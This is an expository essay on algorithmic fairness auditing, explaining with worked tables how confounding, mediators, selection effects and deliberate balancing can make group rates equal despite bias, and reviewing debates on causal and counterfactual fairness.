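Some fairness checks require groups to have equal error rates, rather than equal outcome rates, among people who should receive the same decision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes this condition, called separation or equalised odds, as equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. In a system that predicts crime, for example, people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to be wrongly labelled high-risk, whichever group they belong to.

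These checks can miss a bias in the same way. Suppose the 10,000 teachers in the example are all competent, and the district also employs some incompetent teachers, whom the system always fires. The false positive rate is then 5.8% and the true positive rate is 100% for both class levels. The system satisfies equalised odds, but in rich areas it fires 25% of competent teachers with low-level classes and 6.75% of those with high-level classes.

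Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, illustrate this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In their simplified setting, each defendant's race, prior convictions and other demographic traits are either all 0 or all 1. One classifier uses only race, another only convictions and a third only the other traits. All three have an error-rate gap of 1, the largest possible, though only the first uses race directly. Because the three inputs match in every record, no one could tell the classifiers apart even with a complete set of records. They would have to inspect the classifier or test it on made-up defendants.

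Zhang and Bareinboim also derive an explanation formula for error rates. Like the formula for rate gaps, it has direct, indirect and spurious terms, so opposing terms can again add up to zero.

An error-rate check gives the spurious term an additional source. It selects people by whether they reoffend, which is a collider if it depends on both group membership and other traits. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are young, and that 70% of young men, 40% of older men, 50% of young women and 20% of older women reoffend. Among people who do not reoffend, 33% of the men and 38% of the women are young. A system that labels all young people and no one else as high-risk would label equal shares of men and women overall, but its false positive rate would be 5 points lower for men. If the system also wrongly labelled enough older men as high-risk because of their sex, the false positive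 rates would be equal.

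## Processes that produce equal rates despite bias

Equal rates hide a bias whenever something else favours the disadvantaged group by about the same amount. In the teacher example that something is a confounder. It can also be a second effect of the attribute, an earlier decision that shaped the records, or a deliberate attempt to equalise the rates. An auditor needs to know which it is, because this determines whether a comparison within strata will expose the bias and whether the average effect is really zero. (Tables without a named source use made-up figures.)

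### Confounding

A confounder hides a bias when the disfavoured group is concentrated where the adverse outcome is rare. In the teacher example, the effect of class level also changes direction between poor and rich areas. In Nabi and Shpitser's hiring rule, the effect keeps its direction, but the link between gender and convictions is extreme. Neither feature is necessary. Here are the same 10,000 teachers with different firing rates:

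| | Fired, low-level class | Fired, high-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 120 of 4,000 (3%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Rich areas | 130 of 1,000 (13%) | 240 of 4,000 (6%) |
| Whole district | 250 of 5,000 (5%) | 250 of 5,000 (5%) |

A low-level class now more than doubles the risk of dismissal in both areas, yet the overall dismissal rate is 5% for both groups. This is confounding in the strict sense. Comparing the groups within each area reveals the bias, and the adjustment formula gives its average size, 4.5 percentage points. Both steps require records of where each teacher works. Without them, an auditor would see only the equal overall rates and have no reason to suspect bias.

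### Offsetting mediators

An attribute can harm people directly and help them indirectly. Suppose an employer marks women down but prefers applicants with a degree, and more women than men have one. In a causal diagram, gender has one arrow to hiring and another to education, which has its own arrow to hiring.

| | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 210 of 600 (35%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
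| Without a degree | 40 of 400 (10%) | 90 of 600 (15%) |
| All applicants | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |

A degree raises anyone's chance of being hired by 25 percentage points, and women are 20 points more likely than men to have one, so education raises women's hiring rate by 5 points. The direct penalty against women lowers their rate by the same 5 points, so men and women are hired at equal rates.

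There is no confounder and the average effect of gender is zero, as in the admissions example where both sexes had a 55% admission rate. Comparing applicants with the same education shows the direct penalty, as long as no unrecorded factor influences both education and hiring.

The route through the mediator may be unfair too. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) discusses a college where women apply more often to certain departments. Rejecting more women because of their choice of department could count as fair, unless the college had lowered admission rates in the departments women tend to choose. If the college also marked men down, equal admission rates would hide two unfair practices, one against each sex.

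### Selection by an earlier step

Many records include only people selected by an earlier decision. For instance, police stop records leave out everyone officers chose not to stop. If the earlier decision was biased, it can hide bias in a later one.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, and half of each are strong candidates. The firm hires 80% of the strong candidates of either sex and 80% of the average men, but only 20% of the average women. It ends up with 800 men, half of them strong, and 500 women, four-fifths of them strong. Some years later it decides whom to promote:

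| | Women promoted | Men promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 160 of 400 (40%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Average | 15 of 100 (15%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All staff | 175 of 500 (35%) | 280 of 800 (35%) |

At each level of ability, the firm promotes women at a lower rate than men. The overall promotion rates are equal because the firm turned away most of the average women when hiring, so the women it employs are abler on average than the men. The bias against women in hiring therefore hides the bias against them in promotion.

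In the graph, gender and ability each have arrows to hiring and promotion. Ability is unrelated to gender among applicants, so it is not a confounder. The two become associated only among staff, because hiring is a collider and the records include only people who were hired.

If the firm has a good measure of ability, comparing staff of equal ability reveals the penalty at promotion but not the bias in hiring, because rejected applicants are not among the staff. An auditor who started from the applications would find that 28% of the men and 17.5% of the women were eventually promoted.

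### Two biased decision-makers in sequence

Two institutions can produce the same pattern between them. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024), in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a court system where juries convict Black defendants more readily than white ones. Prosecutors are biased too. They charge Black people even on weak evidence, but white people only on strong evidence. The example, which Di Bello and colleagues adapted from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), concerns an error rate: the share of innocent defendants whom juries convict. It has no figures, but these would fit:

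| | Innocent Black defendants convicted | Innocent white defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Weak evidence | 60 of 300 (20%) | None tried |
| All | 120 of 400 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

When the evidence is strong, an innocent defendant is twice as likely to be convicted if Black. The overall rates match because prosecutors also bring 300 weak cases against innocent Black people, and juries reject most of them. If the table covered all defendants instead of only the innocent ones, the same numbers would show that an ordinary rate check could also miss the bias.

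This too is selection rather than confounding, because race and the strength of the evidence both influence who stands trial. Comparing defendants who face strong evidence reveals the juries' bias. The weak cases can't be compared by race because none of the defendants are white. The absence of white defendants suggests that prosecutors are biased, but confirming this would require records of the people they decided not to charge.

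Di Bello and colleagues show that the offset is possible with Bayes' rule:

P(convicted | innocent) = P(innocent | convicted) × P(convicted) / P(innocent).

Suppose that P(convicted) and P(innocent) are both k times as high for Black defendants, while P(innocent | convicted) is the same for both groups. The factor k then cancels in Bayes' rule, so innocent defendants face the same risk of being convicted whatever their race.

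An ordinary rate check would find the bias in this version, because juries convict Black defendants k times as often overall. The conviction rates of guilty defendants differ even more. Suppose that 20% of white defendants are innocent, that juries convict 60% of white defendants, and that 10% of the people they convict are innocent. With k = 1.25, juries convict 30% of innocent defendants in both groups, but 67.5% of guilty white defendants and 90% of guilty Black ones. This version therefore fails equalised odds, which Di Bello and colleagues call classification parity. It would pass only if the weak cases also lowered the conviction rate of guilty Black defendants to that of guilty white defendants.

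This kind of offset can occur in error rates because they depend on both the threshold that a decision-maker applies and the distribution of risk in the group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality. A group with a higher false positive rate may face a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or it may have a higher base rate. By the same reasoning, a group that faces a lower threshold can have the same false positive rate as everyone else if its base rate is lower.

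### Uneven treatment within a group

An advertiser who wants to keep women out of a job can still show the advertisement to equal shares of women and men. It only has to pick the women who are unlikely to want the job and the men who are likely to want it:

| | Women who see the advertisement | Men who see the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in the job | 50 of 500 (10%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
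| Not interested | 450 of 500 (90%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues call this subset targeting in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They also describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which a firm deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to build a case against selecting the group in future. A milder version, which they learned of from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, apparently occurs in hiring. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, so the firms interview the required number but take less care to invite the best ones.

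A similar pattern can arise without malice. In another example from Dwork and colleagues, one group steers its most talented students towards engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the reverse. An organisation that ignores group membership and recruits equal shares of both groups from finance will therefore get the weaker students of the first group and the stronger students of the second.

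Plečko and Bareinboim give a numerical example in which a company makes offers to all men with a high test score and half of those with a low score. It also makes offers to all women with a low score and half of those with a high score. Half of the men and half of the women score high, so 75% of each group get an offer.

In the causal diagram for the advertising example, gender and interest each have an arrow to seeing the advertisement, but no arrow connects them, so there is no confounding to remove. The adjustment formula gives an average effect of zero because it combines two opposite effects: compared with men of the same interest level, interested women are 80 points less likely to see the advertisement and uninterested women are 80 points more likely. An auditor who compares women and men at each level of interest will find the bias only by looking at the differences separately.

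Equal rates for a group also don't protect its subgroups. Suppose the law protects HIV-positive people, and a company wants to avoid customers with AIDS. If 20% of HIV-positive people have AIDS, the company can reject everyone with AIDS, along with 20% of HIV-negative people, and still reject both groups at the same rate. It would lose a fifth of its HIV-negative customers unless it could pick people who would not have bought anything, though Dwork and colleagues describe the lost business as small.

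*Capuchin* (Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical admissions process that depends on gender and an unobserved factor with two equally common values. The process admits every man and no women when the factor has one value, and every woman and no men when it has the other, so half of each sex get in. Each applicant would have had the opposite result with the other gender, but no comparison of the records could show this, because an auditor can't divide the data by a factor that nobody recorded.

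### Deliberate balancing

In most of the examples so far, the rates match by coincidence. But a decision-maker who knows that others will judge the process by its rates may make them match on purpose, by adjusting one step to make up for another. For example, an employer whose written test fails too many Black candidates may promote more of those who pass, as in the US case *Connecticut v. Teal*.

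Balancing can create a bias where none existed. Suppose a district's firing system ignores class level and depends only on location. Half of the schools are in poor areas, and class levels are distributed as before. The district wants equal firing rates, so it raises the rate for low-level classes by 1.5 points and lowers the rate for high-level classes by the same amount:

| | Before: low-level / high-level | After: low-level / high-level |
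|---|---|---|
| Poor areas | 5% / 5% | 6.5% / 3.5% |
| Rich areas | 10% / 10% | 11.5% / 8.5% |
| Whole district | 6% / 9% | 7.5% / 7.5% |

Before the change, the system had a rate gap but no bias, because the whole gap came from location. After the change, it has no gap, but a low-level class raises the risk of dismissal by 3 points everywhere. The graph has gained an arrow from class level to firing, and the result is a case of confounding that a comparison within areas reveals. (If the district were offsetting a mediator, the average effect would be zero.)

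Clustering algorithms sort people into groups by similarity, for example to decide who sees which advertisement. In *Fair Clustering*, Bayer, Plečko and colleagues (2023) show that if the rate gap between such groups of people is zero, the direct effect must exactly offset the indirect and spurious parts of the gap. In their example, people of different races have the same browsing habits but tend to live in different countries, and country influences which cluster a person is placed in. Forcing each cluster to contain equal shares of each race then makes race itself affect the placement.

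In tests on US census data and the COMPAS data, Bayer and colleagues found that balanced clustering brought the rate gap close to zero but left small direct and indirect effects. An algorithm that ignored the protected attribute left almost no direct effect but noticeable indirect and spurious effects.

Plečko and Bareinboim prove a related theorem about prediction. They consider linear models in which an attribute, confounders and mediators influence an outcome, with the strength of each arrow drawn at random between −1 and 1. For each model, they take the most accurate linear predictor with no rate gap. The probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all zero is itself zero. They also prove that, for some margin, at most a quarter of such models have all three effects within it. They do not give the margin's size, so the remaining effects could be small.

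Three standard methods were also tried on the COMPAS data: reweighting the training data, adding a parity constraint to training, and using a different decision threshold for each race. All three substantially reduced the rate gap, but none reduced all of the effects to zero.

Some deliberate offsets may be fair. Di Bello and colleagues consider a city where segregation has led Black people to live closer to high-crime areas. Witnesses therefore see innocent Black people near crime scenes more often, which raises their risk of wrongful conviction even if the witnesses are unprejudiced. A court could correct for this by giving such testimony less weight when the defendant is Black. Di Bello and colleagues defend the correction with a principle they call causal equal protection:

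P(convicted | do(race = Black), do(innocent)) = P(convicted | do(race = white), do(innocent)).

The principle requires that race make no overall difference to an innocent person's risk of conviction, but it allows effects of race to cancel each other out. The firing system after balancing would fail a similar test, since class level does change a teacher's overall risk of being fired. The court offsets one effect of race with another, whereas the district offsets the confounded part of the difference in firing rates with a new effect of class level. Because the principle covers only the total effect, juries would also satisfy it if they were harsher on innocent Black defendants in half of all cases and more lenient by the same amount in the other half.

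Whether rates are equal also depends on what the decision-maker counts. In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to change how it delivers housing advertisements, and built the Variance Reduction System to reduce differences between groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) points out that the settlement's measure is based on impressions instead of people. An advertisement that 1,000 men see once and 250 women see four times has equal impressions for both groups. The settlement also lets Meta reduce disparities by showing an advertisement to fewer people overall. In experiments with real advertisements, the system reduced the differences but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. An alternative method lowered costs and reached more people in every group.

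A decision-maker may balance the wrong quantity without knowing it. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies systems that predict people's outcomes and then make decisions under a parity constraint on those predictions. On real income data, about a third of the original disparity in true outcomes remained, although it had disappeared by every measure available when the decisions were made.

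### Two colleges

Comparing groups within strata can also suggest a bias that does not exist. Salimi and colleagues use two invented colleges to show how both kinds of check can fail. They give the admission rates, and the headcounts below, for 1,000 women and 1,000 men at each college, follow from them:

| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| College I, department A | 160 of 800 (20%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
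| College I, department B | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| **College I, total** | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |
| College II, department A | 400 of 500 (80%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| College II, department B | 100 of 500 (20%) | 400 of 900 (44.4%) |
| **College II, total** | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Both colleges admit men and women at equal rates. College I admits people based on their hobbies, which differ by gender. In the other college, department A favours men and department B favours women, but most applicants of each sex choose the department that favours the other. If the departments treated women as they treat men, 68% of women would get in (80% of the 800 in department A and 20% of the 200 in department B, or 680 of 1,000). Likewise, 68% of men would get in if the departments treated them as they treat women. The actual rate is 32% for each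 sex. Both lose 36 points, so comparing their rates doesn't reveal the bias.

College II admits every qualified applicant and nobody else, and half of each sex are qualified. Even so, both departments admit a smaller share of women than of men. Salimi, Howe and Suciu (2019), in *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness*, explain how this could happen. Women apply to the two departments in equal numbers, but the qualified ones mostly choose department A. Few men apply to department A, and all who do are qualified. The choice of department therefore depends on both gender and qualifications, which makes it a collider. Within each department, the men are better qualified than the women, and a comparison by department mistakes this for discrimination. (Both papers give the unequal rates in department A as 0.8 and 0.2, but the second figure is the women's rate in department B. The men's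 rate in department A is 1.)

Salimi and colleagues propose a definition, justifiable fairness, that gives the right answer for both colleges. The user first lists the admissible variables, through which gender may legitimately influence the decision. Here, the only one is department. The process is fair if setting an applicant's gender doesn't change the chance of admission when we also *set* the admissible variables, alone or with any others. If all of College I's applicants had to apply to department A, the department would admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the college is unfair. If all of College II's applicants had to do the same, its department A would admit the qualified half of each sex, so that college is fair.

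To apply this definition, an auditor must know what else influences the choice of department. A college that admits only on qualifications could produce the same figures as College I. Suppose 32% of each sex are qualified, and half of the qualified applicants of each sex choose each department. If most unqualified women choose department A and most unqualified men choose department B, the table is exactly the same. An auditor who knows only each applicant's gender, department and admission result could not tell whether College I discriminates in both departments or in neither.

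## Whether a protected trait can have a confounder

In the teacher-firing example, a school's neighbourhood is an obvious cause of the group attribute, class level, and it also influences the risk of dismissal. Discrimination law protects traits such as sex, race, religion, age and disability rather than class level, and it is less clear what could influence those traits. If nothing does, a confounder may be unable to hide a bias against the groups that rate checks usually cover.

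The answer differs from trait to trait:

| Attribute | Possible common cause of the attribute and a decision |
|---|---|
| Criminal record | Heavy policing of a neighbourhood, if employers also look at home addresses |
| Religion | Education, if it makes people less religious and more employable |
| Disability | Years of dangerous manual work, which can injure people and leave them without other experience |
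| Race | Nothing in the person's own life, but possibly the history of the family |
| Age | None, since it depends only on the date of birth |
| Sex | None that is obvious, since it is close to random at conception |

The first three can have confounders in the ordinary way. For example, people change religion. In the US General Social Survey, the share of respondents who changed their reported religion at least once within four years ranged from about 20% to 40%. The dispute is about the last three.

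### The no-causes argument

Suppose that nothing influences the attribute and that the records leave nobody out. The attribute is then like a coin toss at the start of life. People with A=1 would have done no better or worse than anyone else under the same attribute value, so

P(Y=1 | A=1) = P(Y₁=1 | A=1) = P(Y₁=1) = P(Y=1 | do(A=1)).

The first step holds because Y₁ is the actual outcome for people with A=1, and the second holds because of the coin toss. The same steps work for A=0, so observing the attribute and setting it give the same rates. The rate gap therefore equals the average effect, so equal rates mean the average effect is zero.

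*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) assumes in passing that the attribute and the outcome are unconfounded, "as expected for demographic attributes". *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) calls this a strong assumption, since researchers normally rely on it only in randomised trials. The paper accepts it as an approximation for birth sex in a whole population, but not for race.

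The argument rules out only confounders as a way for equal outcome rates to hide bias. A mediator can still offset a direct penalty, as with the employer who marked women down but preferred applicants with degrees, and opposite effects on different people can cancel out.

### Shared history

A child's race and a family's wealth both come from the parents. Fawkes and colleagues note that in the United States a child's race is correlated with the family's education, its socio-economic status and the neighbourhood of birth. These were there before the child, so the child's race did not cause them, and all of them can affect decisions about the child decades later.

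The Standard Fairness Model of Plečko and Bareinboim allows for such links. This template sorts variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may influence, and confounders that it does not influence. A two-headed arrow between the attribute and the confounders means that an unrecorded factor may have influenced both.

A confounder in this model need not cause the attribute. Suppose the unrecorded history H affects both the attribute A and the family's wealth C, and wealth affects the outcome Y, so that A ← H → C → Y. Strictly, H is the common cause. But if H affects Y only through A and C, comparing people of equal wealth blocks this path, and the adjustment formula works without any record of H. Wealth can therefore hide an effect of race just as location hides an effect of class level.

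Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to COMPAS, where non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. In their diagram, two-headed arrows join race to age and gender, while ordinary arrows run from race to past offences and the degree of the charge. In *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), they attribute most of the confounded part of the gap to age. Religion and age can be linked in the same way. Di Bello and colleagues discuss an algorithm that uses age as evidence of guilt, and observe that religious groups may differ in age although religion doesn't affect a person's age.

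A study of deaths in intensive care illustrates how large such links can be. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) applied the template and counted age, sex and socio-economic status as confounders, because these may be correlated with race or ethnicity without being effects of it. In Australia, Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other patients, which lowered their risk of dying.

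Age is a fairly safe choice of confounder. Socio-economic status is harder to defend, because if discrimination keeps people poor, their status is partly an effect of ethnicity and should count as a mediator.

Neighbourhood, the closest counterpart to a school's location, raises the same problem. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder. Kusner and colleagues, in an example about predicting crime, assume that race influences where people live because of historically segregated housing, which makes neighbourhood a mediator. If the table of firing rates showed race instead of class level, the average effect of race would be 8.6 points if neighbourhood were a confounder and zero if it were a mediator.

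The choice depends partly on whether "race" describes one person or a family over generations. If it describes one person, the neighbourhood they were born into can't be an effect of their race, because it came first. If it describes a family, the neighbourhood can be an effect, because segregation put the family there on account of its race. Kusner and colleagues lean towards the family reading, suggesting that if race is protected, the mother's race, which influences it, should normally be protected too. Fawkes and colleagues reply that this only moves the difficulty back a generation, since the parents' race is correlated with the same features of their own childhoods.

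Researchers currently assume much of the answer. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) uses the Standard Fairness Model and its assumption that no hidden confounders link the groups of variables. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) rules out arrows from a defendant's charge or prior offences to age, sex or race, because people have those attributes first. That is reasonable, but the attributes and the charge or prior offences could still share a historical cause.

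Researchers can't reliably settle this question from the data either. *Causal Humility* (2026) compares three causal graphs for Adult, a widely used set of US census records on income. No path from a protected attribute to income is fully directed in all three. One graph has a direct path from sex to income but no directed path from race. The records also contain no direct measure of inherited wealth or historical disadvantage, through which a shared history would act.

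### Selection into the records

An attribute with no causes can still be associated with other influences on the outcome if the records leave people out. This happened in the promotion example, where the women on the staff were more able than the men because hiring was biased.

Fawkes and colleagues make the point with law school admissions, the main example in *Counterfactual Fairness*. The records cover only people who had a college grade average and had taken the admission test. If sex were effectively random among them, the male applicants, had they been born female, would all have gone to college, taken the test and earned the same distribution of marks as the actual female applicants. This is doubtful if society steers women away from law, and almost certainly false for the 1950s, when many women had little access to college.

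For the Adult dataset, Fawkes and colleagues can rule out the assumption. The dataset includes everyone in the underlying census records who meets fixed conditions, such as positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. Women are 47.5% as likely as men to be in it. Women with a qualifying job are in the dataset with probability 1. If sex were as good as random in both the population and the dataset, then by Bayes' rule, men who would have had the same job if they had been women would be in the dataset with probability 1/0.475, or about 2.1. No probability can exceed 1, so sex can't be as good as random in both.

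Passing this test would not show that a dataset is safe. Fawkes and colleagues say that an analyst should be able to argue that nobody was left out, that inclusion did not depend on the relevant traits, or that the influences on inclusion happened to balance exactly.

In the intensive care records, Indigenous Australians were more likely to survive than other patients of comparable age, health and diagnosis. Plečko, Secombe and colleagues doubt that this reflects better treatment or biology. Indigenous people were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason, and the researchers suspect that poor access to primary care leads to admissions for preventable conditions. These less severe cases would lower the group's death rate, so selection into intensive care would make a group with worse earlier care appear to have an advantage.

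### Counterfactual fairness and equal rates

The same assumptions are central to a dispute about counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed. A prediction is counterfactually fair if a person would have had the same chance of each result had their protected trait been different and everything it does not influence stayed the same. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this criterion is much the same as checking whether groups have equal outcome rates.

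A counterfactually fair predictor has equal rates across groups if it relies on background factors, such as a student's underlying knowledge, and no arrows in the causal graph lead into these factors or into the protected attribute. Both groups then have the same mix of background factors. Since changing the attribute would not change anyone's prediction, both groups also get the same mix of predictions.

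Rosenblatt and Witter's second theorem shows the reverse, that anyone can turn a predictor with equal rates into a counterfactually fair one. To do this, they treat the predictor's output as the background factor and then predict that factor unchanged. The output has the same distribution in both groups, so it satisfies the independence assumption, and the new predictor makes no further use of the attribute. They acknowledge that they get to choose the causal model.

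Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first theorem for this special case but rejects the second. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, objects that calling a number a background factor does not make it a cause.

In his counterexample, test scores follow a bell curve in each group, and the predictor rates people by how many standard deviations they are above their own group's mean, so both groups get the same distribution of ratings. Whether the ratings are counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's score and the score the same person would have had in the other group. If the correlation is 1, someone two standard deviations above their group's mean would also be two above the other group's mean. If it is 0.5, that person would on average be only one above, so the rating would usually change.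 Nobody can observe both scores, so nobody can estimate the correlation, however much data they have.

Silva is right about the second theorem for audits. An auditor wants to know how the actual process treats people, and can't pick a causal model that makes the process fair. The first theorem, which depends on the no-causes assumption, is less disputed. A system that fired teachers by location alone would be counterfactually fair, since changing a teacher's class level wouldn't change the decision, but it would have unequal firing rates.

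Fawkes and colleagues read the original definition as requiring every cause of a protected attribute to be protected too, which would exclude such a system. Silva replies that the definition never required this. Fawkes and colleagues also prove that, even if sex is as good as random in the population, counterfactually fair predictors are guaranteed to have equal rates in a dataset only if sex is also as good as random in that dataset.

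### The Berkeley admissions data

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied to its graduate programmes. The six largest departments together admitted about 44% of men and 30% of women. Yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. One admitted 82% of women and 62% of men, and the most selective admitted 7% of women and 6% of men. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, the 1,835 women who applied to these six would have received about 556 places, compared with the roughly 557 they did receive.

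A table of admissions by sex and department looks just like the table of dismissals by class level and location, but the causes differ. Location influences class level, whereas an applicant's sex influences the choice of department and not the reverse, so department is a mediator. If nothing confounds the comparison, the average effect of sex is the whole 14-point gap against women.

An auditor who mistook department for a confounder and applied the adjustment formula would instead find a lead of a little over 4 points for women. (The lead is not zero because the formula gives a large weight to the department that admitted 82% of women, to which few women applied.)

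Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, who published the figures in 1975, concluded that the admissions committees were on the whole fair. In their view, women had been "shunted by their socialization and education" towards crowded fields with less funding.

But the similar rates within departments don't prove that the committees were fair, because the records have no measure of qualifications. If only exceptionally strong women applied to engineering, equal admission rates there could hide a penalty against women. Comparing rates within departments could also mislead an auditor if applicants' home states influenced both their choice of department and the decision. Department would then be a collider, as it was at College II.

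### Whether anyone can set a person's race

So far, the argument has assumed that one can separate a person's race or sex from the rest of that person's life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny this. They start with religion, arguing that belonging to one consists in having certain beliefs and practices, so these are not effects of belonging. They argue that race and sex are similar, and that causal graphs mistakenly show parts of these categories as their effects.

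A causal graph must be modular, meaning that one can set each variable without thereby setting another. An arrow from sex to choice of department therefore implies that deleting the arrow would leave the meaning of sex unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that the meaning would change.

An example from Hu's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML...* shows the practical difficulty. Jamal, a Black student, has a grade average of 3.7 at a school Hu describes as mostly Black. To judge whether an employer treated him fairly, we need to know how it would have treated his white counterpart, Greg. Greg could have a 3.7 at the same school, a 3.9 there to allow for the school's racial gap in grades, or a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby to allow for the national gap. The employer might call back one version of Greg and not another.

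If a person's school and neighbourhood are part of what race is, they are neither confounders nor mediators, and a rate gap cannot meaningfully be divided into an effect of race and a part due to confounding.

A common reply is to study perceived race instead. In a well-known audit study, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding ones. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the gap in callbacks measures the effect of the name. Silva calls the objection an "old favorite zombie". He argues that some aspects of race may still be causes even if no single action changes everything about race.

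*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* offers a different reply, in which race relates to its parts as red relates to crimson. When a bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it pecked because the object was crimson or because it was red. Changing someone's race likewise means changing some of the attributes that make it up. An analyst must state which attributes make up race and defend that choice. Neighbourhood is separate from race and may be a confounder if race consists only of appearance and ancestry, but it may be part of race if race also includes housing and employment conditions.

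Switching to perceived race or a recorded label also changes which variables are confounders. Outside an experiment, a name or an address can influence what race an official perceives and can affect the decision for other reasons. Earlier events become confounders too. If the attribute at Berkeley is the sex marked on the application form, the applicant's life as a man or a woman influenced both the mark and the choice of department, but the mark did not influence that choice. Department is now a confounder, and the figure adjusted for department is the right one for the average effect of the mark, if there are no other confounders.

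The hypothetical university admitted 55% of each sex despite a 14-point penalty for men in every department. The average effect of being a man is zero there, but the average effect of "male" on the form is −14 points. Confounding hides this penalty behind the equal rates, as it does for the teachers. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar choice for law schools. Changing an applicant's sex at birth could alter grades and test scores. Changing it at the moment of application leaves both as they are, which isolates what the admissions office does but leaves out any discrimination that had already affected the applicant's grades.

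## How likely cancellation is in theory

A confounder hides a bias completely only if it offsets the average effect exactly. In the teacher example, this required a firing rate of exactly 6.75% for teachers of high-level classes in rich areas. Under fairly general assumptions, exact cancellation has probability zero. But auditors accept rates that are roughly equal, and approximate cancellation is much more likely.

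### Exact cancellation and faithfulness

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent. For example, if location were the only link between class level and firing, the two would be independent among teachers in the same kind of area. Data are *faithful* to a graph if they contain no independencies except those that the graph implies. In the teacher data, the system fires 5.8% of teachers at either class level, so class level and firing are independent. The graph does not imply this independence, because an arrow joins class level to firing, so the data are unfaithful.

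Researchers assume faithfulness mainly when they use algorithms to reconstruct a causal graph from data. With three variables, the popular PC algorithm links two of them only if they are associated both overall and after controlling for the third, as Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues explain in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2013). In the teacher data, class level and firing are associated within areas but not overall, so the algorithm would leave out the link between them and treat location as a collider, a common effect of both. The resulting graph would have arrows from class level and firing into location, wrongly implying that firing a teacher can change her school's neighbourhood.

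The usual defence of the assumption is a theorem. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013), which dates from 1995, proves it for variables with a limited number of values, like those in the teacher example. Seven numbers describe that example: the share of schools in rich areas, the share of low-level classes in each kind of area, and the four firing rates. The overall rates are equal only when these numbers satisfy one polynomial equation. The solutions form a surface with no volume in the space of possible values, just as a sheet of zero thickness takes up no room in a box. If the seven numbers come from any smooth probability distribution, the chance that they satisfy the equation is therefore zero.

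*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends this to much broader classes of models. It shows that an arbitrarily small change can make an unfaithful model faithful, and that a faithful model stays faithful under any small enough change. It also notes that nobody can test faithfulness without some knowledge of the graph.

### Near cancellation

The theorem is about exact equality in a whole population. Meek concludes that the interesting problems with real data concern *near* violations of faithfulness, and the teacher example shows how wide a range of cases can produce them.

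Let s be the share of classes that match their neighbourhood, meaning low-level classes in poor areas and high-level classes in rich ones. The original example has s = 0.8. If the four firing rates stay the same and half of the schools are in each kind of area, the system fires 0.25 − 0.24s of the teachers with low-level classes and 0.02 + 0.0475s of those with high-level classes. The gap is

low-level rate − high-level rate = 0.23 − 0.2875s.

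| s | Fired, low-level class | Fired, high-level class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0% | 4.4% | 8.6 points |
| 0.7 | 8.2% | 5.3% | 2.9 points |
| 0.8 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 3.4% | 6.3% | −2.9 points |

The rows differ only in the confounding, and the average effect of a low-level class is 8.6 points in all of them. The gap is zero at only one value of s, but it is smaller than one point for any s between about 0.765 and 0.835. If s were equally likely to take any value from 0.5 to 1, an auditor who tolerated a one-point gap would pass the system 14% of the time.

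The 80% guideline can be far more lenient. If the auditor compares firing rates, the system passes when s is between about 0.75 and 0.84. If the auditor compares the shares of teachers who *keep* their jobs, the system passes for any s above about 0.12. It passes even at s = 0.5, where there is no confounding and the full 8.6-point gap is visible, because the lower share, 87%, is more than four-fifths of the higher one, 95.6%.

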